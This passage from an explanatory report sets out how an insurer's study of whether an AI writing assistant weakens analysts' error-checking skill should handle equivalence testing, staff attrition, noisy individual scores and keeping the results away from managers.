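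Finding no significant difference wouldn't show that the assistant is harmless. Trattner recommends deciding in advance the largest difference that would be too small to matter, then checking that the whole 90% interval lies within that limit. With 290 analysts per group and a limit of 0.2 standard deviations, the estimate would have to fall within about 0.08 of zero. The researchers should also register this plan before they see any scores. Bloom and Moore registered theirs in May 2026, after the firm had run the experiment in 2024 and 2025, and two of their outcomes repeat analyses the firm had already done.

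### Keeping track of people who leave

A group's average can change just because some workers leave. Bloom and Moore therefore list departures as an outcome, to see whether gains come from workers learning or from weaker workers leaving. AI could also affect who leaves, for example if strong analysts get bored checking Copilot's drafts.

The insurer should ask everyone at the start for permission to contact them after they leave, and pay former staff to take the later tests. It should also keep testing people who move to other jobs within the firm, even if they no longer write reports. In Trattner's study, 474 of the 552 participants (86%) completed a follow-up after about eight days, and keeping people for two years will be harder.

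The easier option is to analyse only the people who took every test, but the lottery then no longer guarantees that the two groups are comparable. If 15% of the analysts in the first teams have left but only 5% of those in the waiting teams, the researchers should calculate how the result would change if the missing people had done much worse, or much better, than the rest.

### Keeping the scores away from managers

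Even a long test measures one analyst's skill imprecisely. Suppose she checks 100 faulty and 100 correct summaries, which could take days. She catches half of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 5% of the correct ones. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* puts the standard error at about 0.25 for such a score on d′, a measure of how well she distinguishes faulty summaries from correct ones. With the false alarm rate held at 5%, her true rate of catching errors could be anywhere from about 31% to 69%.

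Work records are no better for this purpose. One of the experienced Norwegian doctors found polyps in 13 of 91 examinations before AI was introduced and in 13 of 47 after it was removed. The rate nearly doubled, from 14% to 28%, but the 95% interval for the change runs from a fall of about 1 percentage point to a rise of 28. A manager who ranked doctors by improvement could therefore be rewarding luck.

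Ranking analysts would also spoil the study, because those who feared for their jobs would cram for the test, cheat or refuse to take it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* proposes rules for studies of students that would also work for employers' studies. Participants can opt out without penalty. A research team holds the results and deletes them after a set time, and nobody uses them to make important decisions about individuals.

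In the study that Bloom and Moore describe, the Stanford researchers see only summary results, while the firm's analysts hold the individual data. That protects workers' privacy from outsiders but not from their employer. For skill tests, the insurer should have a university or another outside body keep the scores. The analysts who take the tests could still see their own results. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* suggests something similar for doctors, who would regularly handle some cases without AI and use the results privately to adjust how much AI help they get.

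To protect the waiting teams as well, managers shouldn't compare them with the first teams when awarding bonuses, since Copilot may make the first teams faster. The insurer should also decide before the first retest how large a loss of skill would make it change the rollout, because the 12-month results may show that the assistant is harmful while the last 400 analysts are still waiting for it.
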